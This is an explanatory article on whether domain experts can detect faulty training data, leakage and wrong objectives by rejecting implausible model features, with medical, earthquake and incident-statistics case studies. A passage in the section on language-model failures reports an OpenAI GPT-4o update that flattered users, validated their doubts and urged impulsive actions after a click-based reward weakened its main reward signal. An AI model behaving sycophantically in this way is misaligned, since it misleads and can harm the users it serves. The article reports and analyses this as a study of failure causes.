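# Can Domain Experts Catch Corrupted Training Data by Vetoing Implausible Features?

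## What is an expert veto on features, and which faults is it meant to catch?

A prediction model learns patterns from past records and applies them to new cases. If the records are wrong, the model usually learns the errors too, and it can still score well if the test cases come from the same flawed records. An expert veto is one proposed safeguard. Someone who knows the subject, but not necessarily machine learning, reviews the features the model relies on and rejects any that make no sense. The idea draws heavily on one medical case.

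*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that trained models to estimate a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other people.

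Asthmatic patients with pneumonia died at a lower rate than the general population because hospitals usually put them straight into intensive care, and the care there worked well. No doctor would send asthmatics home because of that pattern, but a model that scored them as low-risk would have supported withholding the treatment that kept their risk low.

If the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural networks had almost certainly found it too. The team could have patched the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma variable, but it worried about other patterns it couldn't see. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia, and nobody would have known. So the project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, but in a single visible weight that anyone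 could change.

### How a veto works

A *feature* is an input variable that a model uses to make a prediction, such as age, heart rate or a history of asthma. The *label* is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, here whether the patient died. *Feature reliance* is how much, and in which direction, the predictions depend on a feature. A *domain expert* is someone who knows the subject that the data describe, such as a clinician. In an *expert veto*, a domain expert rejects a feature, or the effect a model gives it, as implausible. The expert can reject a feature, such as a billing code, from its name alone, but needs to know the direction of an effect to reject it, as when a model treats asthma as making pneumonia less dangerous.

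The procedure runs from training a model, through displaying its feature reliance and asking the expert, to investigating whatever the expert rejected. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, went through all of it on a problem outside medicine. Lateral spreading is the sideways slide of wet ground in an earthquake. They trained a model on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using five features: groundwater depth, strength of shaking, elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river. Then they drew the model's curve for each feature. Where groundwater lay less than 0.7 metres down, the curve lowered the odds of spreading. That is the wrong way round, because shallow groundwater saturates more of the soil. (The engineers acted as their own experts here, so this is a demonstration of the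 steps and no test of how well outsiders would do.)

The engineers' objection to the curve was sound physics, but it didn't explain why the curve had that shape. They went back to the data and found that only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and only 2 of those had spread. They suspect that something missing from the features, such as soil type, had kept the other 19 in place. They replaced the curve with one that falls steadily as the water gets deeper, and also reworked the terms for shaking and river distance. The share of test sites that the model classified correctly then fell from 80% to 75%, mostly because of extra false alarms.

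### What the expert sees

An expert can only reject what is on the page, so the choice of display matters a good deal.

The simplest display is an importance list, which ranks features by how much the model depends on them. There is no agreed measure of this dependence. Caruana and colleagues mention the drop in AUC when a feature is removed, the accuracy of the feature on its own, and the largest contribution it can make for any patient, and they found that a mixture of these worked well. A list is quick to read and will expose a feature that shouldn't be there. It would have been useless for catching the asthma error, because it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. A doctor who saw "asthma" in a list of things that predict death from pneumonia would find it sensible.

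Feature attribution puts the direction back, one prediction at a time, by assigning each feature a share of the credit. The most widely used version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model's average predicted risk of death is 10%, and that for an 85-year-old with asthma it predicts 14%. Reveal the age first, and the expected prediction goes up to 20%; reveal the asthma, and it comes down to 14%. In that order age gets +10 points and asthma gets −6. Now start with the asthma. The expected prediction drops to 8%, then climbs to 14% once the age is known, so asthma gets −2 and age gets +6. The Shapley value is the average over both orders: +8 for age and −4 for asthma, which together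 account for the step from 10% to 14%. With more features there are more orders, but the recipe is the same:

Shapley value of a feature = average, over all orders, of (expected prediction just after revealing the feature − expected prediction just before)

A feature that hasn't yet been revealed to the model still needs a stand-in value. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) describes three common choices: a fixed reference value, values drawn from the feature's overall distribution, or values drawn from its distribution given the features already revealed. The choice can change the resulting attribution, and the averaging also blurs effects that two features produce jointly, so the attribution can mislead an expert about what the model does.

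An *additive model* avoids most of this by having a structure simple enough to draw. It sums one separate curve per feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here y is the label and E[y] its expected value, x₁ to x_D are the features, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that the model learns from the data. The function g sets the scale. For a yes-or-no label, E[y] is a probability p, and g turns it into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), so that the contributions can simply add up. Many versions also allow a few terms for pairs of features, which an expert can read as a heat map. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, a software package for such models, describe each curve as a lookup table: find the patient's value, read off the score, add the scores. In a worked example from Hsiao and colleagues, the baseline is 0, two features contribute −0.36 and +0.13, and their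 pair term contributes +0.25. The total is +0.02, and 1/(1 + e^−0.02) gives a probability of about 50.5%. (The paper prints the total as −0.02 and the probability as 49.5%, a slip of sign.)

Caruana and colleagues fitted a model like this to one of the old pneumonia datasets, with 46 features and 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a much less readable method (AUC 0.857 against 0.846). The age curve rises from about −0.25 below age 50 to about +0.35 at 85 and over, which by itself multiplies the odds of death by roughly 1.8. The asthma term was negative, as it had been twenty years earlier. So were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so an expert can delete the asthma term without raising or lowering the predictions overall, or redraw it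 with the opposite sign.

Reviewing the curves becomes a burden in large models. The same researchers trained a second model, for hospital readmissions, on 3,956 features. Nobody is going to study thousands of graphs, and an expert who starts with the most important ones can easily miss a fault in a minor term.

Another option is to show experts if-then rules. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) used them in a model of when children in intensive care could come off a ventilator. Training began with small decision trees, in which each path makes a rule, such as "age under 10 and respiratory rate under 30". A further fitting step discarded the less useful rules and kept 46 of 96. For each remaining rule, 25 clinicians saw the typical values for the subgroup of patients who fit it, next to those for the full training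 sample. They judged on a five-point scale whether the subgroup's chance of success 12 hours later was higher or lower, taking under 30 seconds a rule.

The clinicians gave their own estimates, whereas someone reading a model's curves approves or rejects the model's estimates. The researchers ranked the rules once by the clinicians' answers and once by the actual success rates in the training data, then divided the gap between the ranks by the spread of the answers. A rule stood out when the clinicians agreed with one another but disagreed with the data. This makes the veto a matter of degree. The veto can still be wrong. Digitale and colleagues suspect that rules about hours on the ventilator confused the clinicians, and that the data were closer to the truth in some of those disagreements.

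### Four kinds of fault

People who propose the veto mostly hope to catch faults in the data, or in the code that handles the data.

*Data leakage* is information in training or testing that would not be available when the model is used, and that makes the model look better than it is. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an early paper on explaining predictions, describes a dataset in which the patient's ID number strongly predicted the label. This would be hard to notice from the raw data and predictions, but obvious from an explanation that listed "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction. The ID number is also a *spurious signal*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

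A *label error* is a label that differs from what it was meant to record, such as a death that a clerk entered as a discharge. A *pipeline bug* is a fault in the code or systems that collect, join, transform or deliver data, or that train or serve the model. One example is a join that attaches one patient's blood tests to another patient.

*Objective misspecification* is a different sort of trouble. The data are accurate, and the designers have trained the model toward a target that differs from what they wanted. Cleaning the data won't help, which is why it is worth telling this fault apart from the others. A few questions do most of the work:

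1. Would correcting the record remove the fault? If so, the record is wrong, and where the wrong entry is the label, this is a label error.
2. Would the information exist at the moment of prediction? If not, it is leakage. (The question concerns the information and not the column. A new patient has an ID number too, but it carries no news about the diagnosis.)
3. Does the code do what its authors intended? If not, it is a pipeline bug.
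4. If all of that is in order and the model still aims at the wrong thing, the objective is at fault.

The categories overlap. A bug in the code that computes labels can produce thousands of label errors, and correcting them helps only until the code runs again, so it helps to ask every question even after one reveals a fault. The four categories also don't cover everything. As far as anyone knows, the Christchurch records were right, the code worked, and lateral spreading was exactly what the engineers wanted to predict. But the model was trained on too few sites with shallow groundwater and had no information about soil.

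### Two hard cases

The records were accurate, since these patients did have asthma and did survive more often than others. One repair that Caruana and colleagues mention, relabelling the asthmatics as deaths to reflect how intensively hospitals had treated them, would have made true records false. There was no leakage either, because a doctor can learn of a patient's asthma on arrival, and there is no sign of a bug. That leaves the objective as the fault, because the label recorded whether patients died after whatever treatment they got, while the admission decision depended on whether they would die without it.

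The pneumonia records were not corrupt, though they arguably had a gap, since they included too few asthmatics who had gone without intensive care. Hospitals can't ethically withhold care from asthmatics to fill that gap. Caruana (2022), in slides for a later talk, calls the unedited model correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone bases treatment on it. An insurer wants to know who will die given the care that people actually get, and for that purpose "asthma lowers risk" is true. A corrupted record would have misled the insurer too, so by this test the standard example in favour of expert vetoes does not involve bad data.

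The other case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The features came from one year's insurance claims and left out race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the next year. The algorithm predicted this cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for instance, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients had costs of $4,995.

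At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. This gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, as a result of unequal access and treatment. When the researchers simulated a selection that gave equally sick patients equal standing, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

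Whether this is a label error depends on what the label was meant to record. If it was meant to record medical need, it is wrong for every patient who needed care and didn't get it. But the manufacturer chose cost on purpose, as most of the industry did, and the cost figures were accurate. The claims data existed before the prediction, and the code worked correctly. By the test above, the objective was at fault. The remedy fits that reading, since Obermeyer and colleagues kept the features and the training process and changed only the label, to an index that combined predictions of health and of cost. In the manufacturer's national data, this cut the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

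A clinician might well have objected to either model. Anyone who saw the sign the pneumonia model gave asthma would object to it. The cost algorithm is harder to fault, because it had no race feature to reject and heavy past spending does go with poor health. Still, a doctor who saw past spending near the top of an importance list could reasonably say that spending is a poor measure of sickness. (Doctors did review many of the patients the algorithm flagged, but they saw case notes rather than feature reliance, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that this undid only a small part of the bias.) In both cases the expert would be right that something was wrong, but the veto alone would not identify the kind of fault, and a team that took it as proof of corrupted data would search accurate records for an error that wasn't there.

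## How often do deployed models fail because of data and pipeline faults?

Whether it is worth searching for bad records after a model fails depends partly on how often bad records cause such failures. Nobody appears to have assembled a representative set of failures in deployed models with an investigated root cause for each. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many models were in use and for how long.

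In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out that aviation has long required reports that analyze what went wrong, while AI has no such rule. They worked instead from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news articles. Outsiders usually know what a system was for and can often find out what technology it used, but they seldom know exactly why it failed. In this scheme an expert infers the likely cause, which is a sensible use of limited evidence but can't reliably show how often each cause occurs.

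Developers hold most of the evidence needed to establish what caused an incident. One example, from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), is whether the instructions given to human raters biased the feedback used to train a model, which nobody could determine from news reports. Access to such evidence may improve because the EU AI Act requires companies whose AI systems pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice also asked for a root cause analysis.

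Researchers have studied public AI incidents in bulk, but have mostly not classified their technical causes. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) starts from 9,705 news articles and classifies how people responded, such as by restricting a system or taking legal action. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compares each of 480 incidents with nine provisions of laws and governance frameworks. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) does examine causes. It narrows more than 800 press-reported cases to 283 in which the technology itself failed, and groups these by what went wrong. But it excludes failures in the surrounding infrastructure, where many pipeline bugs occur.

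Well-known companies also account for many of the incidents in these collections. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), Tesla deployed the system in 39 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database and Facebook in 36, about 6% each. A faulty risk score at a regional hospital is unlikely to get as much attention.

### What company records show

Companies' own records are better evidence of causes, because the engineers who fixed a fault usually wrote down what it was. The best-known review of such records, *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), examined outages in one of the largest and oldest continuous pipelines at Google, drawing on almost 15 years of experience with such systems. It classified the outages as ML (machine learning) or non-ML, and as distributed or non-distributed. A distributed system spreads its work over many machines, so it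 can fail in ways that a single computer can't, for instance through errors in job scheduling. The review concluded that most of the outages were "not ML-centric" and had more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, lecture notes by Huyen (2022), reports that 60 of the 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by McGlohon of Google, instead gives percentages, with 30% of the failures "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The figures don't quite match, since 60 out of 96 leaves 37.5% for machine learning. Perhaps some failures were related to machine learning without being inherent to it.

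Data faults can be in either category, "not ML-centric" or "ML-centric", so they can't be counted from the split of 60 to 36. Huyen's examples of the 60 failures that were not ML-centric include scheduler mistakes, which need not corrupt any data, and incorrect joins of data from several sources, which do. Huyen also lists problems with collecting and processing data among the failures that are specific to machine learning.

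The sample covers only the times one pipeline broke, at one company with unusually strong engineering. It may therefore leave out models that kept running but gave slightly worse predictions. In a later talk, *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) says that once a model is stable, drops in its quality, too, often come from stalled pipelines, resource shortages or serving settings rather than from the modelling. This is an experienced engineer's judgement and isn't based on a count.

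Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied more recent incidents at Microsoft, from June 2020 to February 2024, in services that run language models such as GPT-4. Their detailed analysis covers only high-severity incidents with a full root cause on file, and company policy kept them from publishing the number of incidents. By symptom, 49.8% were performance degradation, 35.7% were failed deployments and 14.5% were "invalid inference", meaning bad output from the model. The fixes are a poor guide to the causes. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes, because engineers in a hurry prefer quick remedies such as going back to the previous version.

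*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 incidents in systems that link several AI components, 97 of them from open-source projects and 53 from companies. An incident qualified only if someone had documented its root cause, and if users had noticed it or it had alerted the engineer on call. The incidents fall into five groups according to where they began:

- retrieving documents (38)
- generating text (31)
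- using outside tools (29)
- coordinating the steps (28)
- fitting the components together (24)

The last group includes data type errors, such as a number arriving as text, which are pipeline bugs. There is no group for faulty training data because the researchers did not set out to classify it, so its absence is not evidence that training data rarely cause trouble in such systems.

### What practitioners remember

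People who build models can describe slow failures that never set off an alarm. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews from mid-2020 with 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They worked on high-stakes uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection. 92% had experienced at least one *data cascade*, in which a problem with data causes a series of harmful effects further along, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

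The most common trigger for these cascades was the messiness of the physical world, reported in 54.7% of the interviews. A traffic camera moves in the wind, or a drop of oil lands on a lens, and a model trained on clean images starts making mistakes. These cascades took the longest to discover, up to two or three years. In 43.4% of the interviews, people described cascades that began when AI developers made decisions about data that required knowledge of the subject. Conflicting incentives came up in 32.1%. One wildlife project got useless data because its field partners often left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes. Poor documentation came up in 20.8%, and one medical robotics project lost four months of data because of it.

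One case comes close to an expert veto. A team in India had deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike, and the patrollers who used it said the locations were wrong. By working through the problem with them, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrollers, who knew the subject but not the software, led the developers to this fault by judging the model's predictions, and nobody had shown them its features.

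The 92% is the share of practitioners who had ever experienced a cascade, not the share of failures caused by bad data. Someone who has deployed twenty models and seen one cascade counts the same as someone who has seen twenty. The researchers also recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, asked specifically about data quality, and relied on people's own accounts. Their definition is broad enough to include problems that don't affect the training data, such as a camera that moves after training.

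*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) is the standard reference on faults that turn up while people are still building a model. It covers deep learning, which uses large neural networks. The researchers read 1,059 items from the code-sharing site GitHub and the programming help site Stack Overflow, but only 149 described faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners supplied another 226 faults, including 27 types that the written sources had missed. The finished taxonomy has 92 types. The team then surveyed 21 other developers, and 95% had come across faults in training data.

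That survey result has the same limitation as the 92%, and many of these faults will have been fixed before anyone used the model. When the team first checked 100 of the GitHub items at random, 97 concerned ordinary programming errors unrelated to deep learning. The team reasonably filtered out such items, so the taxonomy can't show how common deep-learning faults are compared with everyday bugs. Judging by that first check, everyday bugs are probably far more common, at least among the ones that programmers write down.

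Few studies have compared data faults with misguided objectives as causes of failure. One exception is *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), a survey of practitioners about why whole projects fail. They most often cited difficulty understanding the problem, followed by data quality and managing expectations. A team that misunderstands the problem may well train its model toward the wrong target, so this is some evidence that objectives go wrong at least as often as data do. The evidence isn't strong, because many failed projects never reach deployment.

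### Two language-model failures

Two incidents from 2025 had something in common for users, who found that a chatbot's answers had got worse. The causes were quite different.

The first case concerned Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates two bugs. One degraded a small percentage of answers from Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. The other affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and two other models between 26 August and 5 September. The full postmortem added a third bug. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the three were a routing error, a wrong setting on some of the specialised chips that run the model, and a bug in the compiler that translates code for those chips. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Sonnet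 4 were misrouted. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems. Detailed user reports helped the company find them.

These bugs were in the part of the pipeline that serves a finished model. Nothing in Anthropic's account points to the training data or the objective. An expert who could have inspected everything Claude had learned would have found nothing wrong, because the damage happened after training.

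The second incident began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions, and OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. Part of the training for such an update consists of scoring the model's answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

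OpenAI doesn't suggest that anyone recorded the clicks wrongly or that the code misbehaved. Some users really do prefer an agreeable answer, and the clicks reflected that. So the fault lay in the objective, because the combined score rewarded behaviour that OpenAI didn't want. (The company calls this an early assessment, and thinks that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may have contributed.)

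Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged flattery. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI launched it on the basis of those results and later said that this was the wrong call. The testers had formed their view by talking to the model, without being shown what it relied on, and their vague unease was hard to weigh against good test results.

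### Why the shares cannot be added up

The figures above measure different things. Google's 96 is a count of outages, the 92% is a share of people, and the 375 faults behind the deep-learning taxonomy come from both bug reports and recollections. Researchers have also counted leakage in published papers, wrong labels in standard datasets and faults in language model training, but those counts don't give a failure rate for deployed systems either.

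Even with a single unit, one failure can have several causes. The four triggers that Sambasivan and colleagues counted add up to 151%, because many practitioners had met more than one. A more recent case shows how awkward the counting can get. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

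1. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make the tool faster. This was a deliberate trade-off, which it later reversed.
2. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once after a long pause. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful.
3. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at coding.

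Users saw one decline, caused by one bug and two regrettable decisions. This could count as one failure or three, since there is no settled convention for counting them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that organisations define, categorise and report AI incidents differently, which makes their records hard to compare. A failure rate is therefore hard to calculate, both because the number of models in use is missing and because the number of failures isn't well defined.

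A larger bias comes from which failures get recorded at all. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that serve language models, separates loud failures from silent ones. A loud failure produces a crash or an error message and alerts an engineer. In January 2026, for example, mismatched server settings overloaded part of Anthropic's system and raised error rates for about two hours over two days. Anthropic published its explanation, *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), on the second day. In a silent failure, the system returns a bad answer that passes every automatic check. One practitioner interviewed for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) recalled that their team had taken a few months to notice that a filter had thrown out a quarter of its data.

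Under-recording silent failures can greatly distort the statistics. Suppose a hypothetical company has 40 loud failures and 60 silent ones in a year, and its log records 90% of the loud ones and 10% of the silent ones. The log then contains 36 loud failures and 6 silent ones, so silent failures make up only 14% of the log but 60% of all failures. Correcting for this would require the real recording rates, which nobody knows.

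Better monitoring has limits because checking a prediction requires the right answer, which may arrive months later or not at all. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Even after someone notices a failure, its cause can be hard to find. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry writing, identifies tracing a fault to the right component as the challenge its sources mention most often.

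A company may never record a wrong objective as a failure. The algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs worked as designed, so an engineer on call would have had nothing to report. Outside researchers showed that the target was wrong. Company logs will therefore undercount bad objectives relative to bugs and bad data, and we can't tell from the logs by how much.

### How many of these faults involve features?

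Data and pipeline faults are routine in machine-learning systems. Nearly all practitioners in one sample had experienced a data cascade, and most outages in one large Google pipeline had causes outside machine learning, some of them in data handling. No source supports an estimate of the percentage of deployed models that fail because of these faults, or shows that data faults are more common than wrong objectives.

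For an expert veto, it matters more how many of these faults change what a model relies on, and nobody has measured that. A fault can do so only if it was there during training and altered the relationship between the features and the label. An overloaded server doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a routing error or a camera that moves after the model is finished. Among Microsoft's high-severity incidents, only the 14.5% with bad output look like candidates at all. Some of those probably arose in serving the model, so in that sample a veto could have helped in at most about one case in seven. (A log that caught more silent failures might give a higher figure.)

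Faults that do get into the training data won't always be visible to an expert either. A join that attaches blood tests to the wrong patients may only weaken the effect of a sensible feature, so the expert would see a slightly flatter but still plausible curve. A filter that drops a quarter of the records at random should leave the curves roughly unchanged, though one that drops all the patients from one ward may change the shape of some. Of the 53 practitioners Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed, 21 worked mainly on computer vision, where the inputs are pixels and an expert has no named features to reject. Probably only a minority of all data and pipeline faults produce an implausible feature, but that estimate is based on the examples engineers happen to give, not on a count.

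## Which kinds of data leakage show up as an implausible feature?

Researchers have counted leakage more thoroughly than any other data fault, though mainly in published science. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers in which researchers criticised the use of machine learning in their own fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan also keep a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024 it had grown to 41 critical papers, which found leakage in 648 papers across 30 fields, and it still showed those totals in July 2026.

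These totals are lower bounds, because most critics read only the papers and not the code, which may contain more errors. They also can't be turned into a rate, because critics tend to look where they expect trouble and their findings range from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 papers, almost a quarter. The totals also depend on what counts as leakage. In an earlier version of the survey, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) reported a higher total, 329 papers, from fewer sources, partly because they included all 62 papers in a review of radiology, for which the running list now gives 16.

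The survey covers models that researchers built to support scientific claims, not commercial products. Most of these models probably never made a prediction that anyone acted on. The survey is therefore good evidence that skilled people often let leakage through, but we can learn little from it about how often leakage harms users.

### Eight ways to leak

Developers normally train a model on some of their records and hold back the rest as a test set. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types, according to what goes wrong with this arrangement. They did not test whether experts could spot each type, so the last column below is a judgement based on how each type works.

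| Type of leakage | What goes wrong | Could an expert see it in the features? |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Developers score the model on the cases they trained it on | No |
| Preprocessing on all the data | Developers fill gaps or copy rare cases before setting the test cases aside | Not in a list, occasionally in a curve |
| Feature selection on all the data | Developers pick features partly because they do well on the test cases | Rarely, since a lucky pick can look like a discovery |
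| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and test sets | No |
| Illegitimate features | A feature stands in for the answer, or is a consequence of it | Often, if the expert knows what the feature records |
| Temporal leakage | Some test cases date from before the training cases | No |
| Non-independence | Training and test cases come from the same people or units | No, unless a feature identifies the person or place |
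| Sampling bias in the test set | The test cases differ from those that the claim is about | Rarely |

Most kinds of leakage don't show up as an implausible feature because the fault is in the test, not in the model. Suppose a hundred patients appear twice in a dataset, once in the training set and once in the test set. The model was trained on the answers for those patients, so its test score is too high. If the developers removed the copies and trained again, the score would fall but the curves would be almost the same, so an expert reviewing the original curves would see little sign of the leak.

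In two examples that Kapoor and Narayanan take from other critics, no feature would have looked wrong either. One study of tissue images had different images of the same patient in the training and test sets, although its claim was about new patients. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so made the task look easier than it is.

Leakage from feature selection is less clear-cut. If researchers search thousands of genes for ones that are associated with a disease, and include the test patients in the search, some genes will correlate with it by chance. A geneticist might find one of these genes surprising, but such studies usually aim to find surprising genes, so surprise is a weak reason for a veto.

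That leaves illegitimate features, the only type the survey doesn't subdivide. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject and depends heavily on the problem. Experts have to make this judgement when they decide whether to veto a feature.

Only 7 of the 41 entries in the Princeton University list of known leakage mention illegitimate features. Those entries cover 228 of the 648 papers, so at most 35% of the papers were reported to have this type of leakage. The true share may be lower, because five of the seven entries also mention other faults without identifying which papers had which. On these figures, an expert who caught every illegitimate feature would still miss most of the leakage that critics have found.

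### Blood-pressure drugs that predict high blood pressure

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used health records covering almost 95% of Maine's population to predict who would first be diagnosed with hypertension, or high blood pressure, in the following year. They trained the model on 823,627 patients and tested it on 680,810 patients from the next year's records. The software started from 15,280 possible features and kept 169, of which 98 were prescriptions. The model reached an AUC of 0.870 on the later records, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier hypertension models.

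The article discusses diabetes, heart disease, mental illness and social conditions as features associated with hypertension, all of which a doctor would find plausible. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) checked the full ranking in the article's appendix and found that five of the six most important features were common drugs for high blood pressure: lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan.

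This is close to an ideal case for the expert veto. A feature-importance list was enough to expose the fault, and any doctor could have read it without knowing how the model worked. But the doctor had to see the right list, and someone who read only the main text would have found nothing to object to.

The type of fault is less clear. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues and Kapoor and Narayanan call it leakage, but the prescriptions came from the year before the diagnosis, so the information did exist at the moment of prediction. Ye and colleagues had excluded everyone with an earlier diagnosis of hypertension. The critics worried that some of the remaining patients already had hypertension and were taking drugs for it, but had no diagnosis in their records yet, and that the study counted them as new cases when a doctor entered the code. If so, the label was also wrong, because some of the cases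 it marked as new were existing ones whose diagnosis was recorded late.

The difference matters for the repair. Deleting the drugs from the model would satisfy the doctor but leave those patients in the data with misleading labels, and other features, such as frequent clinic visits, might still pick them out. (Some of these drugs also treat heart failure, so a prescription alone doesn't prove that a patient has hypertension.)

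The critics asked for a corrected AUC but did not offer one. To show how large such an effect can be, they predicted intensive care admission in a different dataset, of patients with COVID-19. Removing mechanical ventilation from the features lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of flagged patients who were admitted to intensive care from 49% to 17%. Ventilation usually starts after a patient has entered intensive care, so it can't help anyone predict the admission.

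Leaky research models are usually not deployed, but Ye and colleagues report that the hypertension model had been deployed in Maine.

### Patient numbers that predict cancer

In 2008 the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, asked entrants to detect breast cancer from X-ray images. The training data came from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Software had already marked suspicious spots in the images and described each with 117 numbers, which the organisers did not explain. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), in *Breast Cancer Identification*, describe how they won, partly by noticing that the patients' ID numbers predicted who was ill:

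| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The team guessed that the organisers had combined data from different hospitals, perhaps a screening centre with few cancers and a treatment centre with many. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases, according to the team's longer account, *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009).

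One task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. Models without the ID number usually made their first mistake within about 200 patients. With the ID number, the team was confident enough to submit a list of 1,020 patients.

Any radiologist would reject "patient ID" as a sign of cancer, but deleting it would have left much of the leak in place. Perlich and colleagues suspected that images from different sources also differed in small ways, such as the average shade of grey. To check, they used the 117 image features to predict which ID group each non-cancerous spot came from. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest group and 0.75 for the highest. A model without the ID number could therefore still be used to infer roughly where a patient's images came from, and so how likely cancer was. They concluded that every entrant had probably benefited from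 this without knowing it.

No expert could have vetoed those 117 features, because nobody had been told what they meant. Even if the features had been named, one such as "average brightness" would have looked suitable for an image model. The ID number was a sign of a larger problem with how the organisers had assembled the data, so vetoing it is useful only if someone then asks why it was predictive.

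The same team won a second contest that year, which was to find cases of hospital-acquired pneumonia in patient records. The records already contained the answer as a diagnosis code, so the organisers deleted the pneumonia codes. This left patients whose only recorded condition was pneumonia with no condition codes. In the test data, any record that was marked as medical but had no condition codes was certain to be a pneumonia case.

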